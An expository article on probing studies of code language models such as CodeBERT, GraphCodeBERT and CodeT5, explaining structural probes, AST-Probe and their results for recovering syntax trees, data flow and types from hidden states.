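# What probes recover from code models: syntax trees, data flow and static types

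## What is a probe, and what program structure does it look for?

A code model is a neural network trained on large amounts of source code. It reads a program as text and predicts missing pieces or what comes next. Programmers use code models to complete, search and translate code, and to look for bugs. A compiler, by contrast, parses the text into a tree, works out which variable each name refers to and what kind of value that variable can hold, and rejects the program if it finds an error. Most code models are trained on text alone, with no labels for where a statement ends or which assignment a value came from.

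Probing checks whether that structure turns up inside the model anyway. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the code from the model's internal vectors, while the model stays unchanged. If the probe does clearly better than guessing on code it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry information about the property. Since about 2020, researchers have probed models such as CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, StarCoder and CodeLlama. These models came out between 2020 and 2023 and are far behind those of 2026, so findings about them are best read as history.

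### Four lines of Python

Take a very small program:

```python
x = 1
y = 2
print(x)
print(y)
```

A parser turns this text into an abstract syntax tree, or AST. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, define it in the way most probing studies do: the leaves are the tokens of the code (names, numbers, operators, brackets) and the inner nodes are constructs such as an assignment or an if-block. The Python documentation happens to use the first line as an example. Python's own parser puts a Module node at the top, an Assign node under it, and under that a Name (x) and a Constant (1). It drops the equals sign, which the word Assign makes redundant. Tree-sitter, a parser common in probing work, keeps every token as a leaf. Without one wrapper node per line, its tree for the whole program looks like this:

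```
module
├─ assignment ── x   =   1
├─ assignment ── y   =   2
├─ call ── print   arguments ── (   x   )
└─ call ── print   arguments ── (   y   )
```

A data-flow edge links two variable occurrences when the value of one comes from the other or is computed from it. The example has two such edges, from the x in line 1 to the x in line 3 and from the y in line 2 to the y in line 4. Both are "comes from" edges. A line like `total = price + tax` would add two "computed from" edges, one from each variable on the right.

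Tokens that are closer in the syntax tree are not always the ones linked by data flow. Along the branches of the tree above, the x in line 1 is four steps from the y in line 2 and five from the x in line 3. But the data-flow edge joins the two x's, not x and y.

A static type is the kind of value an expression can hold, worked out without running the program. Here x and y are both integers. The code doesn't state this, but a type checker can infer it from the literals 1 and 2. In Java, the declaration `int x = 1` would state the type explicitly.

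These structures belong to different layers, and it helps to keep the layers apart:

- Syntax is what a parser can establish: which tokens form a statement, and which statements sit inside which blocks.
- Static semantics covers scope (where in the program a name is valid), data flow and types. It takes more than a parser, but still no execution.
- Runtime behaviour is what happens when the program runs. This one prints 1 and then 2.

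Swapping the x and the y in the last two lines keeps the tree's shape and inner labels, but the data-flow edges now cross and the output becomes 2, then 1. Changing the 1 to a 5 changes the output but leaves the tree's shape, the edges and the types the same. So a model could represent all three structures perfectly without representing what the program prints.

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) gives an example on the border between the first two layers. A Java snippet declares a variable y inside an if-block, then uses it in a print statement outside the block. The snippet parses because every statement is well formed, but it doesn't compile because y does not exist outside the block.

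Researchers use the word "semantic" loosely, which can mislead a newcomer. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies it to control flow, data flow and dependencies between statements, all of which a tool can compute without running the code. Other researchers have used it for spotting a misspelled type name, which is not runtime behaviour either.

### From text to hidden states

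Code contains too many distinct names for a model to treat each one as a single unit. Buratti, Pujar and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Software Naturalness through Neural Language Models*, counted more than 4 million distinct tokens in the C code of just 100 repositories. A tokenizer therefore splits rare names into frequent pieces, called subtokens, so that `getStatus` becomes something like `get` and `Status`. Syntax trees and data-flow graphs are defined over whole tokens, so a prober needs a way to get from subtokens to whole tokens. Troshin and Chirkova average the vectors of a name's subtokens.

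Those vectors are the hidden states. The model first gives each subtoken a starting vector, which encodes its identity and its position. It then passes the whole list of vectors through a stack of layers. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, write this as

$$H^{\ell} = \mathrm{Transformer}_{\ell}(H^{\ell-1}), \qquad H^{\ell} = [h_0^{\ell}, \ldots, h_n^{\ell}],$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. Inside each layer, components called attention heads decide how strongly each token draws on each other token. This mixing is the reason that probing is interesting at all. At layer 0 the two x's of the example differ only in position. A few layers up, the vector for the x in line 3 may also hold something about line 1.

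The model's design and training determine what context gets mixed into each token's vector. In next-token training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, with everything later hidden. In masked-token training, random tokens anywhere in the snippet are hidden, and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. Decoder models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama use next-token training, encoder models such as CodeBERT use masked-token training, and CodeT5 combines an encoder with a decoder. In a decoder, the hidden state of the x in line 1 cannot contain anything about line 3, because later tokens are hidden. Any trace of the data-flow edge therefore has to be in the later token's vector.

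### CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT

Two encoders appear in nearly every study. One is *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020), which has 125 million parameters and was trained on functions in six programming languages, 2.1 million with documentation and 6.4 million without. Its two training objectives don't use syntax trees, data-flow edges or types. In masked-token prediction, 15% of the tokens are chosen for masking and the model predicts them. In replaced-token detection, a simple generator swaps in plausible wrong tokens and the model marks each token as original or replaced.

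GraphCodeBERT (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) has the same architecture as CodeBERT, 12 layers with hidden states of 768 numbers, and started from CodeBERT's trained weights. To add data flow, Guo and colleagues extracted each function's data-flow graph with a parser and appended its variables to the input, after the comment and the code. An attention mask let one variable attend to another only if an edge joined them. Alongside masked-token prediction, the model trained on two new tasks. In edge prediction, it had to recover the hidden edges of 20% of the variables. The probability of an edge between two variables was the dot product of their vectors, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. In node alignment, the model had to match each variable in the graph to the code token it came from.

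Using data flow modestly improved performance on everyday tasks. On a code-search benchmark, GraphCodeBERT scored 0.713, while a version without data flow scored 0.693, the same as CodeBERT.

When a probe finds data-flow edges in GraphCodeBERT, it finds something the designers put there on purpose. Finding them in CodeBERT would be more informative, because they would have to be a by-product of predicting text. Comparing the two models can't fully separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount, because GraphCodeBERT had CodeBERT's training plus 200,000 further batches.

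### Running a probing experiment

A probe can test, for example, whether CodeBERT's hidden states contain data-flow edges, using much the same procedure that *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) describes for properties of whole methods.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights do not change from here on, so whatever the probe finds was there before.
2. Collect labelled examples and their vectors. A static-analysis tool supplies the right answers: for each pair of variables, "no edge", "comes from" or "computed from". The code then goes through the model, and the prober stores the hidden states at every layer.
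3. Train the classifier. Only its own weights change. It gets the vectors and the labels, and never the source text.
4. Test it on code that it did not train on. Karmakar and Robbes use 10,000 Java methods per task, 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test.
5. Compare the score with a baseline, and repeat for each layer.

The classifier in step 3 is usually a linear probe, which only weighs and adds the entries of the hidden state. For a pair of tokens, Troshin and Chirkova join the two vectors end to end. With CodeBERT that gives 1,536 numbers, and the probe computes

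$$s = W_1 h_i + W_2 h_j + b,$$

with one score in $s$ for each of the three labels; the highest score wins. That comes to about 4,600 adjustable numbers, next to CodeBERT's 125 million. The formula also has a limitation that is easy to miss. It adds up evidence from the first token and evidence from the second, but it never multiplies one vector by the other, so it has no general way to check whether the two match. A linear probe that finds edges is leaning on what each hidden state already holds about its own token's role.

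The classifier is kept this weak because, as Karmakar and Robbes argue in choosing a linear layer, if only a complex probe can solve a task, the probe may be learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's vectors. Researchers can test for this with control tasks, in which the same probe has to learn random labels. Selectivity is the gap between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task. Instead of a linear probe, Ma and colleagues use a small neural network, Anand and colleagues train no classifier and look at how the vectors cluster, and structural probes learn a linear map under which distances between vectors match distances in a tree. Troshin and Chirkova tried both a linear probe and a three-layer network and got similar results.

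Step 5 is needed to interpret the score, because a simple rule can also score well. In the four-line program, a rule that only compares names would find both edges, with no false ones, by matching x with x and y with y. But it would miss both edges in `total = price + tax`, where the names differ, and it can report false edges when a program assigns a new value to an existing variable. In an example from Guo and colleagues, x occurs four times, and the last occurrence gets its value from the second or the third but not from the first. A probe can also score well because one label is much more common than the others. Karmakar and Robbes point out that in Troshin and Chirkova's test of whether a variable has been declared, always answering "yes" is right 90% of the time.

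Four measures come up again and again:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the edges a probe reports are real) and recall (how many of the real edges it reports); macro F1 averages this over all classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.
- Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, uses all four cells of the table of right and wrong yes/no answers, and is about 0 for guesswork.
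- Spearman correlation compares two rankings, for instance true and predicted distances in a tree, and is 1 when the order agrees completely.

The formula for the third, with T and F for true and false and P and N for positive and negative answers, is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The choice of metric affects how good a probe appears. The example program has four variable occurrences, which form six pairs, two with an edge and four without. A probe that always answers "no edge" has an accuracy of 67%, but a macro F1 of 0.4 and, by convention, a Matthews correlation of 0.

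### From English to code

Probing started with models of human language. Researchers found that translation models hold information about tense and voice, and that they could partly recover whole grammatical trees from BERT, Google's 2018 English model. Code was an obvious next subject, with the big advantage that a parser automatically produces a tree known to be correct.

In early work from 2020, Buratti and colleagues at IBM trained a BERT-style model called C-BERT on C code and had it label every token with the kind of syntax-tree node it belongs to. This requires context, because a character like `*` means multiplication in one place and "follow this pointer" in another. C-BERT labelled 97 to 98% of tokens correctly in FFmpeg, a multimedia library, and about 81% in QEMU, a machine emulator. An older type of network got about 95% on FFmpeg and between 66 and 74% on QEMU. Buratti and colleagues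 described the task as probing the model, but they also adjusted the model's weights while training it on the labels, which is strictly fine-tuning. The result shows that a model of this kind can learn the labels, but not whether it had the information beforehand. Feng and colleagues also used the word "probing" that year, for a fill-in-the-blank test in which CodeBERT had to choose between `max` and `min`. That test left the weights unchanged but had no trained classifier.

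The first study devoted to probing code models with frozen weights came from Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*. They set four tasks on Java code, each with 10,000 samples spread evenly over the possible answers:

- code length, in five size ranges;
- the syntax-tree label of a token, out of 20 possible labels;
- cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code (the four-line program, having no branches, scores 1);
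- invalid types, where half of the snippets contain a misspelled type name such as `flaot`.

They ran linear probes on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and the smaller CodeBERTa. As a reference they added BERT, which had trained on English. The accuracies, in percent, were these:

| Model | Code length | Syntax label | Complexity | Misspelled type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
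| BERT | 76.05 | 89.90 | 42.65 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15 | 89.45 | 41.40 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35 | 92.55 | 40.80 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10 | 85.50 | 46.70 | 97.20 |

The probe results look impressive compared with chance, but few do compared with BERT, a model trained on English. BERT did best on code length, beat two of the three code models on syntax labels, and came second on complexity. Detecting misspelled types was the only task on which all three code models beat BERT, and GraphCodeBERT did better on it with 100 training samples than BERT did with 10,000. But noticing that `flaot` is odd is closer to spell-checking than to working out the type of an expression.

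Karmakar and Robbes thought the code models had probably encoded these properties less well than expected, and did not conclude that BERT understands Java. The design of the tasks probably also explains part of the result. The syntax-label probe worked from a single token, and many tokens largely determine their own label. Any model that preserves the identity of its input will therefore do well on that task, whatever language it was trained on.

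One result from their larger 2023 study, which covered 15 tasks and eight code models, fits this reading. The task was to name the category of a keyword or symbol. The tokens in each category were split between training and test, so the probe might train on `int` and `double` and be tested on `float`, and memorising tokens no longer helped. BERT got 54.0% and the best code model got 79.2%, the widest gap on any task. Over the 15 tasks as a whole, though, three of the eight code models still did worse than BERT.

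## Can a syntax tree be rebuilt from a model's hidden states?

Labelling tokens one at a time, as Karmakar and Robbes did, is a weak test of syntax because a syntax tree also specifies how tokens group together. In `x = a * b + c`, the multiplication sits inside the addition, and a model can represent that only by relating several tokens to each other. The methods for reading such groupings out of hidden states come from research on English sentences.

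### Turning a tree into distances

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) represents a syntax tree as a table of distances between words. The distance between two words is the number of branches on the path between them. The paper uses dependency trees, in which every node is a word, so two words at distance 1 are direct neighbours and the full table determines the tree.

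Their structural probe is a matrix $B$ that multiplies every hidden state. Training adjusts $B$ until the squared distance between two multiplied vectors comes close to the distance between the two words in the tree:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big) \approx d_T(w_i, w_j).$$

The training objective adds up the errors over all pairs of words in all sentences $s$. It divides each sentence's total by the number of pairs, so that long sentences don't dominate:

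$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|.$$

The probe learns only $B$, and the same $B$ has to work for every sentence, so the probe can succeed only if the model already arranges its vectors consistently.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not establish why. Geometry may be part of the reason. Suppose that every branch of a tree is a step of length 1, at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, two words $k$ branches apart then have a squared distance of exactly $k$. So squared distances can reproduce any tree perfectly, given enough dimensions, while plain distances generally can't.

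Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances back into a tree by linking the words of each sentence so that the total length of the links was as small as possible. With layer 15 of BERT-large, 82.5% of the links were right, compared with 48.9% when each word is linked to the next. ELMo, an older language model, reached 77.0% with its trained first layer and 59.8% with a randomly weighted layer instead. The trained models clearly contain information that the baselines lack, although the size of the gap depends on the measure. On Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances, ELMo's trained layer scored 0.83 and the random layer 0.73.

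### The structural probe on code

Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, trained the same kind of matrix on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, using Python, Java and PHP snippets of up to 100 tokens. In a syntax tree of code, unlike a dependency tree, every token is a leaf, so the smallest distance between two tokens is 2. This is the distance between tokens directly under the same node, such as the `x` and the `=` of an assignment. Exact distances between all the tokens would still largely determine how the tree branches, but not the labels of its inner nodes. For example, the assignment `x = 1` and the comparison `x < 1` have trees of the same shape, so their distances are the same.

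In Python, the average Spearman correlation was 0.60 for CodeBERT's input embeddings, which are the vectors before the first layer. It rose to 0.69 after one layer and peaked at 0.85 in layer 5. GraphCodeBERT reached 0.86, also at layer 5.

The rise from 0.60 to 0.85 must come from context, because the input embeddings contain none, but training may not account for all of it. In the English experiment, putting a random layer on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.73, partly by adding information about word order. Wan and colleagues did not test an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the rise reflects what CodeBERT learned and how much any mixing of neighbouring vectors would provide. They also took GraphCodeBERT's higher score as a sign that adding program structure to the training helps. A difference of 0.01 is weak evidence for that,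 especially as GraphCodeBERT also trained for longer.

In another experiment they tried to get trees out of the models without training a probe at all. They measured how different each token was from the next one, cut the snippet at the largest difference, and cut each part again in the same way until only single tokens remained. They then compared the result with the real tree. The F1 scores for Python, out of 100, were these:

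| Source of the tree | F1 |
|---|---|
| Balanced trees | 16.79 |
| Random trees | 16.93 |
| Left-branching trees | 18.49 |
| CodeBERT's input embeddings | 19.13 |
| Right-branching trees | 26.36 |
| CodeBERT | 45.37 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.34 |

A right-branching tree splits off one token at a time, starting from the first. Building it requires no knowledge of the code, but it beats the other baselines because syntax trees of code tend to branch to the right. GraphCodeBERT scored almost twice as high as the right-branching baseline. Its advantage was largest for constructs that don't fit this pattern, such as assignments, where right-branching trees recovered 8.34% and GraphCodeBERT recovered 72.88%.

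The two best scores come from attention, although these results are often cited as evidence about hidden states. For GraphCodeBERT, Wan and colleagues compared the attention patterns of neighbouring tokens in a single head of layer 8, and for CodeBERT they used the average over all heads of that layer. They also tried hidden states and got worse trees. The table shows only the best combination of layer, head and distance measure. Picking that combination requires knowing the correct trees, so the method isn't entirely free of supervision even though it involves no training.

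Wan and colleagues then added a term that biases every tree toward leaning right. This raised GraphCodeBERT's score to 54.80 and CodeBERT's to 50.18. They concluded that the models don't capture the rightward lean of code very well. But the added term also lowered CodeBERT's score on assignments from 70.47% to 56.12%.

### AST-Probe: labels as well as branches

Hernández López and colleagues aimed to recover the entire syntax tree, including the labels of its inner nodes. A probe predicts numbers and classes, so they first needed a way to convert a tree into lists and back into the same tree. They adapted one from a method for parsing English.

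The conversion starts by making the tree binary, so that every inner node has exactly two children. There are three rules:

- A node with more than two children gets helper nodes, written ∅, which group the surplus children.
- An inner node whose only child is another inner node merges with that child, and the merged node keeps both labels. Tree-sitter, for example, puts an `expression_statement` node above an assignment, and the two become `expression_statement-assignment`.
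- If a chain of inner nodes ends in a single token, the chain disappears and its label moves to the token. The token `break` gets the label `break_statement` in this way.

Take `x = a + b`, leaving out the `expression_statement` label for brevity. The assignment has three children (`x`, `=` and the sum), and so does the sum (`a`, `+` and `b`). Each needs one helper node. The number in brackets is the height of a node, counted from the bottom:

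```
assignment (4)
├─ x
└─ ∅ (3)
   ├─ =
   └─ binary_operator (2)
      ├─ a
      └─ ∅ (1)
         ├─ +
         └─ b
```

Three lists describe this tree. The lists $d$ and $c$ have one entry for each gap between neighbouring tokens. These entries record the height ($d$) and label ($c$) of the lowest node that contains the tokens on both sides of the gap. The list $u$ has one entry per token and stores the labels that the third rule moved to that token.

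| Gap | Lowest shared node | $d$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` and `=` | assignment | 4 | assignment |
| `=` and `a` | helper | 3 | ∅ |
| `a` and `+` | sum | 2 | binary_operator |
| `+` and `b` | helper | 1 | ∅ |

So $d = (4, 3, 2, 1)$, and $u$ consists of five empty entries, because no token in this line carries an extra label.

The rebuilding algorithm looks for the largest value in $d$, splits the tokens there, labels the new node with the matching entry of $c$, and repeats the procedure on both parts:

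1. The largest value is 4. Split `x` from `= a + b` and label the node "assignment".
2. In `= a + b` the values are 3, 2 and 1. Split `=` from `a + b`; the node is a helper.
3. In `a + b` the values are 2 and 1. Split `a` from `+ b` and label the node "binary_operator".
4. Split `+` from `b`; the node is a helper.

Deleting the helper nodes and reattaching their children restores the original tree, in which the assignment has the children `x`, `=` and a sum, and the sum has the children `a`, `+` and `b`.

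Only the order of the values in $d$ matters. The list $(9.1, 4.0, 2.2, 0.3)$ would produce the same tree, so a probe doesn't have to predict the exact heights. This example is easy because a list that falls steadily from left to right describes a right-branching tree, which the simplest baseline gets right without using the code. For `x = a * b + c` the list is $(5, 4, 2, 1, 3, 1)$. The 3 at the gap before the plus sign is higher than the two values before it because the product forms its own group. A probe can rank that gap correctly only if the hidden states contain something about the precedence of `*` over `+`.

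### The syntactic subspace and the three losses

Hernández López and colleagues assumed that a model stores syntax in one part of the space of its hidden states, which they call the syntactic subspace, $S$. Every hidden state then splits into a part inside $S$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$h_i = P_S(h_i) + P_{S^\perp}(h_i).$$

The probe discards the second part. Like the structural probe, it uses a matrix $B$, but the rows must all have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Hewitt and Manning's matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, while an orthogonal projection can only keep a direction or drop it, so it picks out a definite subspace whose size researchers can measure.

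The probe makes all its predictions from the projected vectors. The predicted value for the gap between tokens $i-1$ and $i$ is a squared distance,

$$\hat d_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i \rVert^2.$$

The probe learns one vector for each possible label in $c$ and $u$. To predict a label in $c$, it takes the dot product of each $c$ vector with the difference between the projected vectors of two neighbouring tokens. For $u$, it uses the token's own projected vector instead. In both cases, it predicts the label with the highest dot product.

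Training minimises a sum of three losses and a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_d + \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_u + \lambda \lVert BB^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The penalty keeps the rows of $B$ at right angles. The loss for $d$ compares gaps two at a time. With $\tilde d_i$ for the true height at gap $i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \sum_{i,\; j>i} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{sign}(\tilde d_i - \tilde d_j)\,(\hat d_i - \hat d_j)\big),$$

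where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A pair of gaps costs nothing if the predictions are in the right order and at least 1 apart.

The other two losses are ordinary classification losses, which fall as the correct label becomes more probable. For $c$, with $v_{c_i}$ for the vector of the correct label and $v$ running over all the label vectors,

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp\langle P_S(h_{i-1}) - P_S(h_i),\, v_{c_i}\rangle}{\sum_{v} \exp\langle P_S(h_{i-1}) - P_S(h_i),\, v\rangle},$$

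and $\mathcal{L}_u$ has the same form with $P_S(h_i)$ in place of the difference.

A small mistake in the order can move a whole branch. Suppose the probe predicts $\hat d = (5.0, 3.5, 1.0, 1.2)$ for `x = a + b`. Only the last two values are in the wrong order, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ is 1.2. But the algorithm splits `a +` from `b`, so one of the two inner nodes is wrong: the rebuilt sum contains only `a` and `+`, and `b` is attached directly to the assignment.

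The probe makes each prediction from at most two neighbouring hidden states, so any information it uses about a distant bracket or an enclosing loop must already be in those vectors. With a 128-dimensional subspace, $B$ has 768 × 128 = 98,304 entries, and each label adds another 128 parameters. The probe therefore has many more parameters than the linear probe for data-flow edges, but less than a thousandth as many as CodeBERT.

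### What AST-Probe recovered

Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe separately for Python, JavaScript and Go, using 20,000 snippets per language for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. They ran it on every layer of five models. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, the CodeT5 encoder and the six-layer CodeBERTa were trained on code, and RoBERTa was trained on English. The two baselines were CodeBERT's input embeddings and a version of CodeBERT that keeps those embeddings but has random weights in all its layers.

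The score is F1 over the inner nodes of the tree. A predicted node counts as correct only if its label, its first token and its last token all match a node in the real tree. These are the F1 scores at each model's best layer:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.7545 | 0.7196 | 0.8218 |
| CodeBERT | 0.7513 | 0.7186 | 0.8134 |
| CodeT5 | 0.7016 | 0.6706 | 0.7792 |
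| RoBERTa | 0.6841 | 0.6580 | 0.7653 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.6679 | 0.6459 | 0.7846 |
| CodeBERT, random layers | 0.3710 | 0.3642 | 0.4692 |
| CodeBERT, input embeddings | 0.3573 | 0.3658 | 0.4589 |

The main result is the gap between the trained models and the baselines. If the probe were doing the parsing itself, it should score nearly as well on any vectors that identify the tokens and their positions, but it doesn't. Adding random layers to the embeddings barely improves the score, and in JavaScript it slightly lowers it. These baselines provide a control that the earlier work by Wan and colleagues lacked.

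The differences among the trained models are harder to interpret. GraphCodeBERT leads CodeBERT by only 0.0032 in Python and 0.0010 in JavaScript, and Hernández López and colleagues declined to say which was better. RoBERTa was trained on English, yet it beats CodeBERTa in two of the three languages, which limits how much of these scores we can attribute to learning from code.

Later work suggests the result depends on the size of the model. In *DeepCodeProbe*, Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) adapted AST-Probe to much smaller networks built for specific tasks, such as finding duplicated code or writing comments. They judged the lists from a binary tree too long for such small vectors, so they derived similar lists directly from the original tree. The networks held syntactic patterns useful for their own task, but only a limited part of the full syntax. Adding parameters helped somewhat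 but led to overfitting.

### Which layers, and how many dimensions?

All five models in the AST-Probe study scored highest in their middle layers. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT peaked at layer 4 or 5 of 12, which agrees with the layer 5 peak that Wan and colleagues found. CodeT5 peaked at layers 6 to 8.

The best layer for recovering syntax from a code model depends on the task. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether two nodes belong to the same small subtree, and it did best between layers 2 and 4 in CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. When the task was to name the syntactic role of a single token, scores mostly rose with depth, and CodeT5's peaked at around layer 10.

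The layer where probe accuracy peaks also depends on the model. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), which covers the newer decoder models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a probe for syntax-tree nodes was most accurate in the earliest layers. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and recovered towards the end, where the model has to produce valid code. This is nearly the reverse of the AST-Probe pattern. But predicting node types is a different task from rebuilding a tree, and the early layers have the most direct information about each token's identity.

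Hernández López and colleagues tested only transformers, the standard attention-based design, and did not examine the effects of fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) covers both a different design and fine-tuning. It compares a transformer with CodeSSM, a state space model, which mixes information along the sequence with learned filters instead of attention. The two models are similar in size and were trained on the same amount of data. Like Anand and colleagues, Wu and colleagues used clusters of hidden states instead of a trained probe. They checked whether held-out token pairs fell in the right cluster, such as the one for pairs that share a parent node.

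After pre-training, CodeSSM represented syntax better than the transformer, so a model can learn this kind of structure without attention. It represented syntax best in layers 8 and 10 of 12, later than CodeBERT did. Fine-tuning on type inference weakened CodeSSM's representation of syntax, especially of the relations between tokens close together in the tree, while the transformer improved on those pairs.

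AST-Probe also estimates the size of the subspace that encodes syntax. Hernández López and colleagues varied it from 8 to 512 dimensions, doubling it each time, and got the best results at 64 to 128 dimensions, which is 8.3% to 16.7% of the 768 available. Hewitt and Manning had found the same range for English, where their probe stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions.

Past that point, Hewitt and Manning's scores levelled off, while those of AST-Probe went down. AST-Probe uses an orthogonal projection, which can't shrink an unhelpful direction, so every extra dimension brings in information about other things at full strength. At 768 dimensions the projection would only rotate the space, and the probe would be working with the raw distances. The figure of 64 to 128 is therefore partly a property of the probe, and it is rough because the sizes tested double each time. It does show that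 a small part of the space is enough to get these scores.

Hernández López and colleagues argued that Wan and colleagues got weak hidden-state trees without a probe because they measured distances over all 768 dimensions at once, which obscured the syntax. Hernández López and colleagues' own falling curve supports this explanation. They also criticised the scoring. Wan and colleagues compared labelled trees with unlabelled binary ones, and represented each inner node by a pair of tokens, one of which they could pick at random. This makes their F1 of 51.34 hard to interpret or compare with AST-Probe's 0.75.

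### How much of the "whole" tree comes back?

The AST-Probe study describes its method as recovering "whole" syntax trees, in the sense that the probe predicts a complete labelled tree for the entire snippet, while the structural probe predicts only distances. The predicted trees still contain errors. For GraphCodeBERT in Python, 75% of the nodes that the probe predicted were right, and it found 76% of the real ones.

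A probe that misses about one node in four will rebuild few trees without a mistake. Hernández López and colleagues did not report how many it got entirely right. As a rough estimate, if the probe found each real node with a probability of 0.76, independently of the others, it would recover every node in a snippet with 20 inner nodes about 0.4% of the time. The true share is probably higher because errors cluster, since one bad split can spoil several nodes. It would still be small for functions of ordinary length, whereas a parser makes no such errors on valid code.

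A baseline using only token identity and position scores about 0.36 in Python, so GraphCodeBERT covers roughly three fifths of the distance from there to a perfect score. However, the scoring is harsh, because a node with the right extent and a nearly right label, such as `augmented_assignment` for `assignment`, counts as a complete miss.

The average doesn't show where the errors are, and Hernández López and colleagues left that question for later. Work on English suggests they may be in the deep parts of the tree. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large with sentences built for the purpose. The probes tended to link words because they were close together. In simple sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For words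 nested ten levels deep, the trained probe did no better than the raw vectors. The probes still beat the baselines by a wide margin overall, and unpredictable words hardly affected them.

Code is routinely deeply nested, with calls inside conditions inside loops. If probes on code models have the same weakness, an F1 of 0.75 may mean that they recover many small groups of tokens correctly but recover the larger blocks containing them much less accurately. The published averages don't show whether this is the case.

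A low score could mean that the model lacks the information or that the probe can't read it. Some researchers argue that the hidden states encode part of the structure non-linearly, which a linear projection would miss.

Hernández López and colleagues hoped that a model's score on their probe would track its usefulness, since GraphCodeBERT was slightly ahead of CodeBERT both on the probe and on tasks such as code search. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested a similar idea for English across a range of language models and found that scores on three syntax probes, including the structural probe, did not significantly predict performance on a benchmark of grammatical judgements. That makes small differences between the rows of the AST-Probe table even less informative.

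In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) used these imperfect trees to locate the faulty lines in AI-written code that looks fine but doesn't do what the programmer asked. They fine-tuned models such as CodeBERT to recognise faulty snippets, rebuilt a tree from the hidden states with AST-Probe's three lists, and compared it with the parser's tree. They assumed that fine-tuning strengthens the syntax that matters for recognising faults and weakens the rest, so the comparison should point to the suspicious lines. The top-ranked line was faulty in 42.5% of cases, and at least one of the top five was faulty in 73.6%. This is evidence that the syntactic subspace is useful, but not that a more complete tree can be rebuilt, because the method depends on the tree being incomplete.

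### Is distance in the tree the right thing to measure?

Ma and colleagues object to the premise behind much of this work. They argue that the number of edges between two tokens is a poor measure of how closely they are related syntactically, and that distances in a tree need not correspond to distances between vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

In one example, a short function compares `a` and `b` in an if-condition and uses `a` again in a return statement. In the syntax tree, the `a` in the condition is 2 edges from `b` and 4 edges from the other `a`. In CodeBERT's vectors the order is reversed, with a distance of 85.45 from `a` to `b` and 65.78 from `a` to the other `a`. In a second example, a function parameter `b` is 4 edges from both the parameter `c` and the word `return`, although `b` surely has more in common with another parameter than with `return`.

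The distances 85.45 and 65.78 are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were measured before any learned map, and nobody expects raw distances to match the tree. A hidden state also encodes which token it belongs to, and two occurrences of `a` share that information. The matrix $B$ is meant to remove such influences, and the Spearman correlation of 0.85 shows that a suitable matrix exists for CodeBERT. The example is evidence against building trees from raw hidden states without a probe, a variant that worked poorly for Wan and colleagues.

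The example with the parameters is more convincing, because edge counts do depend on arbitrary choices. In the four-line program from the previous section, the `x` in line 1 is four edges from the `y` in line 2. Restoring the wrapper node that Tree-sitter adds to every line increases the distance to six, even though the code is the same and a programmer would say its syntax is too.

Anand and colleagues point out that edge counts still carry some information, because the distance from a keyword to a name often identifies the name's role. In a Python function, the function's name is at distance 2 from `def`, ordinary parameters are at distance 3, and parameters with default values are at distance 4. They limited their own distance test to values from 2 to 6 because, they argue, larger distances don't distinguish anything useful. That seems a sensible compromise. The structural probe treats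 all distances alike, so much of its score may come from pairs of tokens that have little to do with each other.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to AST-Probe, which ranks the heights of the nodes that neighbouring tokens share instead of counting edges between tokens. These rankings, together with the labels, reproduce the tree exactly. The wrapper nodes make no difference, because each has a single child and merges with it. Ma and colleagues separately object that AST-Probe's notion of syntactic distance comes from work on natural language and may not suit code. They don't say what goes wrong as a result, but the three lists can represent code trees, since the conversion loses no information.

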